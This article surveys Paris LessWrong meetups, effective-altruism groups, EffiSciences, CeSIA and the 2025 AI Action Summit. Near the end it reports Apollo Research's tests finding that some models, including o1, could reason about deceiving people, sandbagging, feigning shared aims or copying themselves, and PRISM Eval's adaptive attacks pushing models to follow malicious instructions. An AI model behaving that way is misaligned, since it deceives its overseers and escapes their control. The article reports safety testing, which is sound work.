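# The Paris rationalist and effective-altruist scene and French AI safety

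## LessWrong meetups and effective-altruism groups in Paris

Small groups of people in Paris have met through LessWrong, a website about reasoning and decision-making, since about 2011. Others later met through effective altruism, a movement that looks for the ways of doing the most good. Some of these people went on to build French organisations that teach, do research and campaign on the dangers of advanced AI, chiefly EffiSciences (2022) and the Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA, or CeSIA (2024). The groups stayed small, and most public information about their size comes from their own organisers.

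The rationalist community consists of people who met through LessWrong and related blogs and who try to reason and decide better. They read about the errors psychologists have found in human judgement, assign probabilities to their beliefs, and check later how often they were right.

Effective altruism (EA) uses evidence and reasoning to find ways to help others as much as possible. In *L'Industrie du bien*, a long French study of the movement, Reus (2019) names the philosopher Peter Singer as a forerunner. Singer argued in 1972 that people in rich countries have a duty to relieve poverty elsewhere. The core organisations began in Oxford between 2009 and 2011. Members of Giving What We Can pledge a tenth of their income, 80,000 Hours advises graduates on careers, and the Centre for Effective Altruism supports local groups around the world.

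AI safety (usually *sécurité de l'IA* in French) is research and policy work meant to prevent serious harm from AI systems, including loss of human control over them. Rationalists were interested in it from the start. LessWrong's founder, the American writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, had spent years arguing that a machine far more intelligent than people could be disastrous if it had the wrong goals, and he wrote many of the site's early essays hoping to find readers who could think clearly about the problem. Effective altruists came to AI safety by comparing causes. Giving What We Can at first asked its members to give to charities fighting extreme poverty but later, as Reus recounts, let them choose the cause. AI safety was then a strong candidate, because a catastrophe that killed everyone would also prevent all future generations from existing, and very few people in the early 2010s worked on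 preventing one. The argument depends on a probability nobody can measure and on how much weight one gives to future people, and many effective altruists prefer to work on poverty or farm animals.

### The meetups

On Saturday 30 April 2011, some LessWrong readers met in a small café near Châtelet. The post announcing the meetup, *Paris Meetup, Saturday April 30th, 2PM*, also includes a short account of it. Six people appear in the group photograph, and a seventh took it. Attendance had "more than tripled" since the previous Paris meetup. If only those seven came, the earlier meetup had one or two attendees.

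At least three of the seven attendees lived outside France. The account mentions an American based in Ireland, a Greek in England, a Russian in Switzerland and a Romanian in France. One of the seven was Yvain, the pseudonym of the writer Scott Alexander, who later started the blog Slate Star Codex and its successor, Astral Codex Ten. The group discussed the weight of squirrels and the morality of killing an astronomical number of characters in the computer game *The Sims*, but the account does not list AI as a topic. They then walked through two gardens and visited Pascal's grave.

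Later records are sparse. Lyon had the country's second LessWrong group by the summer of 2013, but Paris was not among the cities with regularly scheduled meetups then or at the start of 2015. The next records come from Alexander's blog, which advertises readers' meetups around the world. In August 2021 Alexander planned to attend about 15 of that season's 170 meetups, mostly in Europe, according to the Astral Codex Ten Podcast's *Meetups Everywhere 2021* (2021). Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 193 + Berlin/Paris Meetups This Weekend* then announced a meetup at the top of the Trocadéro gardens on 10 October. Astral Codex Ten's *Meetups Everywhere 2022* (2022) says the blog's meetups coordinator also planned to come to Paris a year later.

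These gatherings drew on an English-language blog, but in February 2024 at least one organiser offered Parisian rationalists an evening of rationalist stories read aloud in French, with lights, music and impersonations.

Recent listings suggest that the Paris group is still active. Astral Codex Ten announced a Paris meetup for 20 September 2025 at Ground Control, a venue in the twelfth arrondissement, and its *Meetups Everywhere Spring 2026* (2026) listed another for 18 April 2026 in a café on the rue Grégoire-de-Tours. The contact person changed between the two, but both entries link to the same Discord server. Bordeaux, Lyon, Nantes and Toulouse also had entries in autumn 2025, as did Dijon, Grenoble, Lyon and Talence (next to Bordeaux) in spring 2026.

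A place on these lists, which cover more than 180 cities, is weak evidence of an active group, because an entry requires only one volunteer. The organiser in Nantes asked for replies by email to learn whether anyone would come, and the one in Talence knew of only one other person likely to come. The Paris entries give a time and a place but no attendance figures, so the seven people who came in 2011 remain the best-documented attendance.

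### Altruisme Efficace France

Effective altruists left more records because they set up a national association, Altruisme Efficace France (EA France), which has staff and reports to funders. Florent Berthet is listed as a co-founder of EA France on the movement's online forum and as a director at EffiSciences on a funding site, so the two organisations shared at least one senior figure. Neither these profiles nor *Altruisme Efficace France*, an entry on the French jobs site makesense, give a founding date for the association. The makesense entry describes its mission as helping people who want to act in the way most beneficial to the world, and helping them to coordinate.

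Much of the association's work is introducing people to ideas that circulate mostly in English. According to EA France's *EA content in French*, the association used a grant from Open Philanthropy, an American funder close to the movement, to hire professionals to translate 16 core articles, about 67,000 words. Volunteers then reviewed the translations. The association also offers career conversations and coaching and runs national gatherings. A one-year post advertised in *Internship, Community-Building (2026)* would support this work. Paris also has regular socials. AE Paris' *Effective altruism 💡 English-speaking afterwork* records 18 people at an evening held only in English so that those who speak no French could join.

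In autumn 2025, EA France reported 1,500 newsletter subscribers, 140 active participants in its Slack workspace, more than 60 people at its yearly retreat, and the equivalent of 1.6 full-time paid organisers for the whole country. It has not updated these figures in its announcements for 2026. Judging by them, the group has a core of perhaps a hundred people, only some of whom live in Paris.

### The group at the École normale supérieure

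The best evidence on why there are so few comes from a student club at the École normale supérieure (ENS) on the rue d'Ulm in Paris, one of several small, highly selective state schools that train researchers and senior officials. The club, Altruisme Efficace ENS Ulm, has existed for some years. It says it runs introductory meetings and projects that combine effective altruism with academic research, and it lists 27 past events. The person who ran it in 2022–23 later wrote a frank account of the year for other organisers.

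The ENS has about 4,000 students, but the organiser estimated that only slightly more than half were within reach, and started recruiting across PSL, the larger university to which the school belongs. This produced about ten members, of whom four or five came to a typical session. After a session that nobody attended, the organiser wrote individually to all 300 people on the mailing list. Eight came to the next meeting, although some recipients found the personal emails a bit creepy. When turnout was lowest, the group moved from its classroom to some couches near a blackboard, where a session with one guest felt less odd.

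Effective-altruism clubs elsewhere usually begin with a "fellowship", a reading course of several weeks with weekly discussion. Students at the ENS did not do the reading, so the organiser replaced it with dense presentations of the material, exercises and half an hour of debate, and ran each session twice a week so that people could choose which to attend. The second semester was for members' own projects and individual career conversations, which the organiser came to regard as the most useful thing the club did. Another organisation, not formally part of the movement, had already recruited some of the previous year's most committed members, though few people attended both groups.

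The organiser also changed the pitch from "maximising your impact" and "doing good better" to improving the world with the help of "reason, evidence and philosophy". The organisers dropped donations, the movement's original subject, from the programme because they expected any talk of money to cause misunderstanding. Some students still thought the members were "weird people giving money to the poor in Africa".

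### French objections

These changes reflected the ENS organiser's view that France, like Italy and Spain, is more hostile to effective altruism by default than English-speaking countries are. The organiser offered several possible reasons: resistance to English and to ideas that arrive in it, pride in a national intellectual tradition, the influence of continental philosophy and social Catholicism, and a less liberal left. According to the organiser, "utilitarianism", the doctrine that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being overall, is close to an insult in ordinary French usage. Peter Singer has a mixed reputation even among French animal-rights activists, some of whom regard his views on disability as ableist.

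This is one person's explanation, based on one club in one year, and more ordinary causes could account for much of what happened. Two thousand students is a small pool for any society to recruit from. The organiser also said that ENS students have no time, but a reader replied that clubs at many universities say this and that quite a few of them later did well. The organiser conceded never having asked students about their timetables. The school's administration showed no hostility. Its careers office was looking for someone to advise students on high-impact careers, and hired the organiser to teach a seminar after hearing the words "effective altruism".

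Reus, writing in the French animal-rights journal *Les Cahiers antispécistes*, objects to whom effective altruism addresses and how it assigns credit, rather than to foreign ideas as such. Reus reads the career advice of 80,000 Hours as a brilliant product of Oxford speaking to young peers at Oxford or Harvard, and until 2018 the organisation's home page openly addressed talented and ambitious graduates. Its ideal is a person who can be credited with a colossal amount of good. One of its articles calls Superman a case of wasted talent because he fought crimes one at a time when he could have delivered vaccines to the whole world at super-speed. Reus replies that Bill Gates did not personally vaccinate millions of people, and that Karl Landsteiner, who discovered blood groups, did not carry out millions of transfusions; nurses and doctors did that work, and the results depended on them just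 as much.

The first half of this criticism fits Paris rather well, since the movement's student club was at one of the most selective schools in the country. The second half has a reasonable answer, and Reus supplies part of it. The advice can be read as a lesson in comparative advantage, that people with rare abilities should use them where few others could take their place. Effective altruists also try to subtract what would have happened without them. Mieux Donner, a French charity that grew out of the movement and raises money for organisations it considers highly effective, directed €175,823 to them in its first year but credits itself with only €112,527, on the estimate that donors would have given the rest anyway. This discount guards against the crudest overclaiming but does not settle Reus's underlying question, because when a vaccination campaign needs both a funder and a nurse,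 each can truthfully say that nothing would have happened without them.

Mieux Donner's experience also bears on the ENS organiser's theory. Its founders first considered hiding their ties to effective altruism. When they displayed them more openly, they met very little resistance and concluded that their fears "were unfounded". They found that most people in France had never heard of the movement, and that most of the few who had heard of it had come across it five to ten years earlier and were now glad to give. This evidence should be discounted somewhat, since people who dislike effective altruism are unlikely to visit a website that promotes it, let alone complain to its staff. The charity also fell far short of its €1 million target, partly, it said, because it had modelled its targets on countries such as Germany and the Netherlands, where effective altruism has more sympathisers. Still,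 a lack of awareness seems to explain the movement's small size in France at least as well as hostility does, and suspicion may be concentrated in the intellectual circles where the ENS recruits.

### EA Summit: Paris

EA France held EA Summit: Paris on 13 September 2025. The event was part of an international series that the Centre for Effective Altruism funds, and with 217 participants, including volunteers, it was the largest in the series so far. Because the aim was to explain the movement's ideas to newcomers, all twelve sessions were in French. They covered subjects including global health, climate change, animal welfare, AI and nuclear weapons. The organisers left out a session on biological risks because they had no speaker who knew the movement's thinking well enough.

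The organisers had never met half of the participants, and the audience was older than usual, with a few pensioners and hardly any students (3.9%). But 89% of participants reported at least some familiarity with effective altruism when they signed up, and 41% said they knew it really well, though the organisers suspect that many overrated themselves. Nearly 63% of those who answered the feedback form were men, and the organisers estimated by eye that at least 90% of attendees were white.

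According to the feedback forms, the two best-attended sessions were the AI safety panel and the introductory talk on effective altruism. But only 73 people, about a third of the participants, returned a form, and EA France warns of a strong selection bias. Nobody counted attendance at each session, and many people skipped sessions they knew they could watch later.

Expenses were high for an association of this size. Participants' fees of €3,978 covered 9.9% of them, so the total must have been about €40,000, or some €185 per participant. That excludes part of the staff's time. The organisers worked roughly 478 paid hours, against the 400 planned, and volunteers gave well over a hundred more.

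Those who filled in the form rated the day 6.1 out of 7 on average, and many said their opinion of effective altruism had improved. The effect on behaviour was much smaller. Visits to the website rose sharply and then fell back. The newsletter gained a handful more subscribers than usual, and requests for individual conversations and applications to the introductory course rose a little. Applications to the national retreat six weeks later fell slightly, perhaps because the two events were so close together. EA France called the effect on its core metrics "positive but slightly disappointing so far" and suggested that most of the value might lie in a stronger reputation for the movement, which could lead to donations and career changes years later. That may be right, but no one can check it, as the organisers more or less admit when they write that cost-effectiveness is difficult to calculate.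 The more tangible gain may have been among existing members, several of whom said that seeing so many people in one room made it easier to take their own efforts seriously.

The movement nonetheless scheduled a second Paris summit for 5 December 2026, this time with a bilingual programme. The announcement, *EA Summit*, invites newcomers, including sceptics, and established members who want to meet their counterparts from the English-speaking world.

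## How EffiSciences trained students and founded CeSIA

EffiSciences recruited at the same selective schools as the ENS effective-altruism club, but offered students courses and technical training rather than membership in a movement. It was founded in January 2022 to direct scientific research towards urgent problems, and chose to focus on AI safety, biological risks and climate change. Open Philanthropy recommended a $9,600 grant for this work and described EffiSciences as "a university student group based in France". By June 2023 it had four employees and about 20 volunteers.

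That month Dana, Ségerie and Berthet published an account of the AI safety unit's work so far. All three belonged to EffiSciences, so the results are self-reported. They set out a four-step plan: exposure, technical upskilling, research and alignment. Students first hear why advanced AI might be dangerous, then learn enough machine learning to work on the problem, then find an internship or a research post. The last step, alignment, means getting AI systems to do what people intend. EffiSciences had worked mostly on the first two steps and wanted more influence on research. It meant to leave the final steps, especially promoting government measures, to other organisations.

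### What the programmes produced

Dana and colleagues reported these results up to June 2023:

| Activity | Scale | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| ML4Good | 2 ten-day camps, 36 participants | 16 "highly involved" in AI safety |
| Turing Seminar | 3 courses, 40 students | 5 seeking further training, 2 due to teach the course |
| Training days | 3 days, 45 students | No figure |
| EffiSciences' own hackathons | 2 events, about 150 students | 3 highly involved |
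| Hackathons designed by Apart Research | 4 events | 3 prizes, no finished publication |
| Introductory talks | 250 students | About 10 still in contact |
| Lovelace study groups | 4 groups of 5 | "Did not work well" |

The organisers considered ML4Good their best programme. They based it on MLAB, a longer machine-learning course in Berkeley, California. Two teachers took 16 to 20 trainees to a rented lodge in the countryside for ten days, at a cost of about €900 per participant. For the first days the trainees programmed for about seven hours a day. They began with PyTorch, a standard software library for neural networks, and went on to build a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, from scratch. They spent the evenings on talks and a condensed reading course on AI safety, and the last days on small projects. Ten days is too short to train a researcher, but Dana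 and colleagues thought most of the benefit came from getting people started.

The Turing Seminar was more conventional, with ten two-hour sessions at ENS Ulm, ENS Paris-Saclay and the MVA master's programme. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, the main teacher, began with what current AI systems could do, then covered how they might become dangerous, and ended with interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network. The organisers admitted that the seminar was not an efficient way to recruit, but they kept it because it gave them credibility with the universities and showed that parts of AI safety were mature enough to teach for credit. CeSIA later called it the first accredited AI safety course in France and asked in a footnote whether it was also the first in the European Union, which Segerie stated as fact in his 2026 CV.

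A training day, which condensed the seminar into one day, cost €100, all of it for food. EffiSciences' own hackathons, in which students tried to make models work on data unlike their training data, cost about €12,000, or €4,000 for each person who became highly involved, roughly twice the figure for ML4Good. The organisers said they should have spent less of the students' time on programming and more on discussing the risks. They also found that talks rarely had much effect without individual contact afterwards.

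The study groups failed. Most members had already attended an ML4Good camp, and the organisers had hoped that groups of five would keep each other working with little supervision. Groups that met online could not agree on times and soon stopped meeting. Some members lost interest, and nobody asked for the help on offer. A weekly Friday meeting at ENS Ulm, with a talk, a discussion and time to work side by side, did better, growing from a couple of people to about 15.

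### The cost of a new AI safety worker

EffiSciences compared these activities using a measure it called the "counterfactual full-time equivalent". This is an estimate of how much full-time work people will do on AI safety in the coming months because of a programme, excluding what they would have done anyway. Two people who each work half-time because of a camp count as one.

The two ML4Good camps cost €32,400, or €900 for each of the 36 participants. The organisers credited the camps with 7.4 full-time equivalents, which works out to about €4,400 per full-time equivalent. The 16 highly involved participants averaged a little under half a full-time post each.

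This would be very cheap, but the figure is weak. The organisers estimated it themselves for months still to come, and they counted study, blog posts and helping to run courses as well as jobs. They also had no comparison group, which is more serious given their own advice to others. They wrote that most of the impact comes from a very small number of people who can be recognised beforehand because they are exceptionally bright or motivated. Such people are also the most likely to have found their way into AI safety without a camp.

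The €900 may also leave out staff time. Later camps cost about €30,000 for 20 people, or €1,500 each, and teachers and other staff were the largest expense. At that price, the first two camps would have cost €54,000, or about €7,300 per full-time equivalent. If the organisers also overestimated their influence by a factor of two, the cost doubles to €14,600. Even that might be a good price for a new researcher, so the cost matters less than whether the estimate of 7.4 full-time equivalents is roughly right.

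The total for all activities was 43 people and 23 full-time equivalents. The organisers' table had a row for the AI safety unit's founders and volunteers, so the total seems to include them, which is another reason it is too high as a measure of teaching.

ML4Good has since become a separate organisation and grown. Carolina Oliveira, then on its staff, told Gergő Gaspar in an interview that it was running 12 camps that year with two full-time employees, plus contractors. Open Philanthropy's *ML4Good* (2025) records a $140,382 grant in January 2025, and Good Ventures, which funds much of Open Philanthropy's giving, lists a later grant of about $954,911 over two years. The camps now last eight days and are free apart from travel, with one track for technical work and another for governance and strategy. ML4Good (2026) advertised four European camps for September and October 2026, three of them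 in France, with about 20 people each. It had also planned camps in Canada and South Africa that spring.

Evidence about what participants do after the camp has not grown as fast. ML4Good names employers of its alumni, including the European Commission and Britain's AI safety institute, but does not say what proportion of alumni work for them. Participants agree to fill in surveys after the camp, but according to Oliveira there is little other follow-up apart from occasional meetups and updates. Segerie reports that 98% of participants would recommend the programme, which shows that they liked it but does not show what they did afterwards.

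Segerie also writes that "hundreds of professionals" have moved into AI safety careers through CeSIA and ML4Good, and counts more than 20 repeats of the camp by other groups. At 20 people a camp, that suggests more than 400 graduates, so even 200 career changes would be nearly half of them. This is possible if "career" is used as broadly as "highly involved" was in 2023.

ML4Good could test this at little cost. A typical round brings in 130 to 150 applications, of which the staff interview about 40 and accept about 20. The 20 or so rejected after an interview would make a fair comparison group, though an imperfect one because the staff choose the most motivated applicants. If both groups reported their jobs a year later, the difference would be much better evidence than a list of employers. No such study seems to have been published.

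### CeSIA's first team and budget

CeSIA grew out of EffiSciences' AI unit in the spring of 2024. CeSIA dated its founding to March in its public announcement, but to May in a funding bid on Manifund, a website where donors choose projects to support. It remained legally part of EffiSciences until it could register separately.

The bid named Segerie as executive director, Alexandre Variengien as head of research, Florent Berthet as head of operations, Manuel Bimich as head of strategy, and Vincent Corruble of Sorbonne University as part-time scientific director. They planned to spend about $338,000 in the first year: $212,000 on salaries, $74,000 on research grants, internships and events, and $52,000 on offices and other general expenses. They had already raised $150,000. By the time of the announcement in late 2024, CeSIA had eight employees and three freelancers.

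CeSIA continued the teaching and worked in three other areas, including governance and public outreach. Its governance staff advised officials, contributed to the consultation for the AI Action Summit and took part in drafting the EU's Code of Practice for AI companies. CeSIA also advised or gave interviews to nine French YouTubers, one of whose videos drew more than three million views in a month. CeSIA estimated that the video had reached almost a tenth of French YouTube users, which would be true only if every view came from a different person in France.

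The fourth line of work was technical research, mainly a benchmark called BELLS. It tests the safeguards around a language model, such as filters for harmful requests, rather than the model itself. CeSIA found that existing safeguards often failed in situations their training had not covered.

Neel Nanda, a well-known interpretability researcher, commented on the funding bid that advocacy, research and training seemed very different things for such a small, new organisation to attempt at once, and asked how worried its founders were about spreading themselves too thin. Berthet agreed that they might have to narrow down, but wanted to try several approaches first and see which had the most effect. More than 15 volunteers were helping. The training already ran smoothly and brought in recruits, and BELLS needed only a few people and gave CeSIA a reason to talk to public institutions. Berthet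 also said that policy advocacy had hardly begun and that public awareness work had about half a post and three or four volunteers.

The argument that the activities support one another is reasonable, but it also shows that research was meant to serve advocacy. In its announcement, CeSIA justified technical research as a way of "creating new narratives that we can then present while discussing AI risks". An organisation that values research for this reason will probably cut it before advocacy.

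By 2026 CeSIA had moved into policy work, which EffiSciences had meant in 2023 to leave to others. Segerie described a team of seven that year, working on French policy, the EU's AI Act and international agreements. ML4Good had left. In May 2026 CeSIA advertised three posts, in policy analysis, communications and operations. Its stated goal for the next 18 months was to prepare to replace voluntary commitments with binding ones.

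Some of the older work continues. Segerie still teaches the Turing Seminar, and CeSIA published further work on safeguards in 2025. Segerie is also an official evaluator for the EU's AI Office from 2026 to 2028, in a consortium that studies the risk of harmful manipulation by AI.

Berthet had said from the start that CeSIA would drop whatever worked least well, so none of this proves that Nanda was right. CeSIA promised in its announcement to evaluate its projects quantitatively, and such an evaluation would show whether it chose its present course because of the evidence or because it ran short of people.

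CeSIA also kept the AI Safety Atlas, a free online textbook that grew out of the seminar. Ryan Kidd, a donor on Manifund, provided most of the money for it. Segerie's CV lists more than 1,000 student users, while CeSIA's *From Nobel Signatures to Binding Red Lines*, a funding bid from December 2025, says "thousands". CeSIA's most detailed published count for training groups is more than 550 students a year, which it attributes to "organic adoption based on merit". But 250 of them come through ML4Good, whose curriculum Segerie designed, so a good part of this adoption comes from the same circle that produced the book.

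### Shared people and funders

Berthet is the clearest personal link between French effective altruism and CeSIA, having co-founded EA France before becoming executive director of EffiSciences and later CeSIA's chief operating officer. Of the other founders, Segerie led EffiSciences' AI unit from 2022 to 2024 and was a teaching assistant at MLAB in Berkeley and at ARENA, a similar course in London. Segerie's CV lists no post in an effective-altruist association. Variengien, who led BELLS according to an OECD biography, had worked at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation in California, and written a master's thesis at Conjecture, another AI safety organisation in London.

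Two co-founders of EffiSciences went on to other French organisations. Siméon Campos went to SaferAI, which works on how AI companies manage risk, and also became an adviser to CeSIA. Jérémy Andréoletti is head of research at the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab and worked with CeSIA in its early days. Both organisations share people with EffiSciences, but that does not mean EffiSciences founded or controls them.

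CeSIA's early donors also come largely from this world. They included Effektiv Spenden, a German donation platform that grew out of effective altruism, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose money comes mostly from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and long-standing supporter of AI safety. Another was Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors and has close ties to effective altruism. It directed over $60 million in 2025, according to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*. In December 2025 Longview recommended that donors give CeSIA $2 million over two years, several times CeSIA's first planned budget, but CeSIA had received none of the money when it reported the recommendation. Some ML4Good participants also come through effective-altruist networks. *Experience Report ML4Good AI Governance Bootcamp Lyon May* is by a mid-career professional who found the camp on the 80,000 Hours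 job board.

There is little sign that CeSIA was formally affiliated with effective altruism. EA France is not among the main donors listed in CeSIA's announcement, and none of the five members of the first board represented it. Four came from organisations working on AI safety or the governance of new technologies, and the fifth came from LightOn, a French AI company. Some of the money was public, as the European Commission's Erasmus+ programme paid for several ML4Good camps. In the announcement, CeSIA wrote of maximising its "counterfactual impact", a term from effective altruism, but did not mention the movement.

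CeSIA seems best described as an independent organisation that draws on a small pool of people and donors who mostly agree about the dangers of AI. This limits what one can infer from its grants. Longview's recommendation means that experienced grantmakers thought well of CeSIA, but they already shared its main assumptions, and a French research agency or ministry would be a more independent judge.

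### Paris laboratories and the lack of internships

The ties with Paris machine-learning research are rather limited and consist mostly of teaching. Corruble, an associate professor at Sorbonne University, is the most senior academic on CeSIA's first team and regularly visits the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a safety research centre in Berkeley. Segerie took the MVA master's in 2020–21, interned in brain imaging at the public research institute Inria, and returned to the MVA to teach the following year. Besides working on the Turing Seminar, he helped assess student projects on AI safety for the programme's course on responsible machine learning. EffiSciences' two-month remote hackathon counted towards the assessment of an AI course at the Collège de France.

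Research posts were harder to find. By 2023 many students who had finished the training could not find a first internship in AI safety, and Dana and colleagues gave this as one reason why the Turing Seminar led so few students into the field. MVA students need an internship, and those who wanted to stay in France found none in AI safety. Dana studied the workings of small transformers as an intern at Paris Dauphine University, under the machine-learning researcher Yann Chevaleyre, but also joined MATS, a mentoring programme in Berkeley, and worked with FAR AI, an American research organisation.

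EffiSciences saw that the students it trained had few places in France to do AI safety research. It planned to offer internships, had taken on one research intern, and hoped to open an AI safety laboratory at a leading Paris university. CeSIA's first budget set aside $50,000 for research grants and internships. The laboratory is not in CeSIA's later plans, which suggests that French students who want to do this research still often have to look abroad.

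Part of the difficulty was that AI ethics, which deals largely with present harms such as discrimination and surveillance, already had a firmer place in French universities. Dana and colleagues found this encouraging. They reasoned that if professors could teach AI ethics and win support for research on it, the most scientific parts of AI safety could gain the same acceptance, and students would no longer have to choose between AI safety and a university career. They called for the two fields to work together.

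A year later, CeSIA's funding bid listed a polarised public debate among the ways the project could fail, and said that CeSIA was "seeing sparks" of the quarrel between AI ethics and AI safety in France. The two fields compete for the attention of the same officials and journalists, and people who study present harms may well see talk of losing control of future machines as a distraction. CeSIA responded by inviting people from both sides, along with companies and regulators, to a series of round tables, which it continued into the weeks before the Paris summit.

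## The AI Action Summit of February 2025

The AI Action Summit, held in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, was the third in a series of intergovernmental AI meetings. The first, at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, focused on the dangers of the most advanced systems, and the second was a smaller meeting in Seoul. France wanted its summit to be mainly about using AI and investing in it. CeSIA, then less than a year old, had to make the case for safety to organisers with other priorities.

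### The French government's position

The French position took shape in a commission of fifteen experts that the prime minister set up in September 2023. Its chairs were the economist Philippe Aghion and Anne Bouverot, who also chaired the board of the École normale supérieure. Its members included Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, and Arthur Mensch, head of Mistral AI, the best-known French developer of language models. *AI* (2024), which the French Artificial Intelligence Commission published that March, proposed public investment of €5 billion a year for five years. The commission worried mainly about economic decline. It calculated that, relative to its wealth, France was investing three or four times less in AI than the United States.

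The commission did discuss human extinction, in a section on whether people should be afraid of AI. It concluded that they should not, writing that "Today's AI will not lead to the end of humanity". It argued that no system could yet outdo people at every task, and that an existential threat should not dominate policy because it was hypothetical and might never appear. But the commission also thought the possibility called for vigilance, and concluded that France must be able to evaluate the most advanced systems and respond to new risks. This was one of the main practical demands of AI safety groups, though the commission rejected most of their reasons for it.

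Parts of the argument are weak. People who worry about extinction are mostly worried about future systems, so the limits of those available in early 2024 do little to address their concern. The commission also wrote that generative AI did not seem to make it easier to produce physical, chemical or biological weapons than searching online does, but the one study it cited, from the RAND Corporation, covered only biological attacks. It even confused two well-known documents. The text describes the 2023 statement that ranked the risk of extinction with pandemics and nuclear war, but the footnote cites an open letter from two months earlier that asked for a pause in AI development. The mistake does not affect the conclusion, but it suggests that the commission had not studied this part of the subject very closely.

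The commission cited a 2023 survey in which 68% of French respondents, 74% of Americans and 79% of Chinese wanted a pause in AI development, which the French campaign group Pause IA also calls for. The commission treated the result as the kind of fear that new technologies usually arouse. It noted that people had once wrongly believed the speed of trains would blind passengers, but that railways did cause accidents that governments had to deal with.

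LeCun told the BBC in June 2023 that fears of AI threatening humanity were "preposterously ridiculous". He argued that human-level AI had not been invented, so asking how to make it safe was like asking in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe. Engineers would work that out as they built it, and would not build it if it turned out to be unsafe. He also thought that people who expected machines to want to take over were projecting human nature onto them. His assumption that developers would stop if a system proved unsafe is doubtful. A company with competitors and billions already spent has strong reasons to carry on, and it may not find out that a system is unsafe until people are using it.

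Other French sceptics thought little of the technology. A deputy quoted in the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 31* (2025), the record of a hearing held just before the summit, said that the minister Jean-Noël Barrot had called ChatGPT an "approximate parrot" two years earlier. LeCun, by contrast, expected machines to become very capable eventually, but either view makes preparing for a loss of control look premature.

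The commission also disagreed with safety groups over open models, which anyone can download, run and modify. It acknowledged that criminals could use them, but replied that openness also helps people who build defences and that more contributors can make a system safer. France also had a national interest in open models, because Mistral and the Paris laboratory Kyutai had both released them. At the hearing before the summit, Bouverot said that open source gave newcomers a cheaper and more agile way to compete, and that France was counting on it to catch up with the United States and China.

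CeSIA feared that open release would give more people the means to misuse models, weaken control over them, and eventually allow some to copy themselves without human help. Once thousands of people have downloaded a model, its developer can no longer correct or withdraw every copy, as it could if the model ran only on the developer's servers. The commission's argument therefore holds only while defences keep up with what the models can do. Benoît Tabaka of Google France told the same hearing that Google kept its most powerful model, Gemini, closed in order to control how people used it, and had released another, Gemma, openly. Google also has commercial reasons for keeping Gemini closed, so his testimony only modestly supports CeSIA's view.

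Parliament heard little about catastrophic risk. Aghion and Bouverot presented their report to OPECST, parliament's science and technology office, on 26 March 2024 (*Compte rendu n° 188*, 2024). Aghion described the fear of AI as a fear of mass unemployment and of power and wealth ending up in a few hands. Bouverot highlighted seven of the 25 recommendations, none of them about the capacity to evaluate advanced systems. OPECST's president, Stéphane Piednoir, wanted "less science fiction" in the debate, by which he meant both the fear of mass unemployment and the hope of miraculous growth. In a summary late that year, OPECST again paired "irrational anxieties" with excessive expectations.

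The seventh of Bouverot's priorities was international governance, on which the commission was more ambitious than most governments. It wanted France to use the summit to launch a World AI Organization with the power to set binding standards for AI systems and for auditing them. The organisation would also review the state of knowledge about AI, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does for the climate. States and intergovernmental bodies would hold half the seats, and individuals representing research, companies, local territories and private bodies that serve the public interest would hold the other half. A separate fund of about €500 million a year would pay for open tools, independent research and other public-interest projects.

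### What the safety groups did

CeSIA's work on the summit began with a submission to the expert consultation that preceded it. CeSIA counted 11 citations of its submission in the consultation's final report to the organisers. The citations are good evidence that someone read the submission, but they may support minor points or record disagreements, and the organisers were free to ignore the report.

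CeSIA also continued its round tables, the Turing Dialogues. It listed Mistral, Mozilla, the OECD and Mila, a Montreal research institute, among the participants. Three French public bodies also came: the data protection authority (CNIL), the cybersecurity agency (ANSSI) and the national metrology and testing laboratory (LNE). The sessions of January and February 2025 were an official side event of the summit. This gave CeSIA some standing, although the summit had about a hundred side events, some organised independently of the government.

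The best-known guests came to a symposium on AI safety that CeSIA co-organised in Paris. Yoshua Bengio, a winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, spoke there with Stuart Russell of Berkeley, co-author of the standard textbook on AI, and Dan Nechita, who had worked on the EU's AI Act for the European Parliament. CeSIA reported that all the panellists were interested in red lines, meaning uses or behaviours of AI that would be banned everywhere. Their agreement was unsurprising, since Bengio and Russell had been warning about advanced AI for years and Bengio had already supported an opinion article by CeSIA calling for red lines. The symposium was probably more useful to CeSIA, a new organisation, as a way to show officials who its allies were.

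PRISM Eval, a Paris company that tests language models, had a larger role in the official programme. The government had invited proposals for "AI Convergence" challenges and received more than a hundred in four working days. A jury from several ministries chose 35. For its challenge, PRISM Eval tested 25 language models with a program that adapts its attacks as it tries to make a model follow malicious instructions. It published a ranking of the models by how long they resisted. *France 2030* (2025), a French government press release issued on the first day of the summit, lists the ranking fourth among ten main results.

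Apollo Research, a British organisation, ran another of the 35 challenges. It built six evaluations of whether advanced models would reason about deceiving people in pursuit of a goal. These tested whether models would underperform on purpose, pretend to share their developers' aims or try to copy themselves elsewhere. Apollo found that some models, notably OpenAI's o1, could reason this way when given a goal and a setting that encouraged it.

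So the French state was willing to promote work on loss of control when it came as a technical test with a measurable result. But the two projects were a small part of a programme that dealt mostly with subjects such as locusts, sheet music, liver disease and robot firefighters. The government did not mention CeSIA or EffiSciences in connection with either.

Researchers from abroad organised much of the rest of the safety programme. The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, which Russell helped to found, held its first conference at the OECD's Paris headquarters on 6 and 7 February. A week before the summit, Bengio and more than a hundred contributors had published the first International AI Safety Report, a review of the capabilities and risks of AI systems. In *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, Laura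 Caroli describes Bengio as "omnipresent" at the side events, several of which dealt with loss of human control.

EA France and the Paris meetup groups seem to have had no part in the summit as organisations. Neither appears in the government's list of challenges, in Bouverot's hearing or in Caroli's analysis, and CeSIA did not name them among its summit partners. Individual members may well have gone to side events.

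### What the summit produced

More than 1,000 people from over 100 countries came to the Paris summit, whereas the British had limited the one at Bletchley Park to 100 people from 30 countries. Sixty-one countries and regional blocs, including China, signed the final declaration, compared with 29 at Bletchley and 11 in Seoul. The declaration was vague, as a text that so many governments could accept was likely to be. The signatories promised to widen access to AI, limit its environmental impact, watch its effect on jobs and cooperate on governance, but the text included few concrete measures for doing so.

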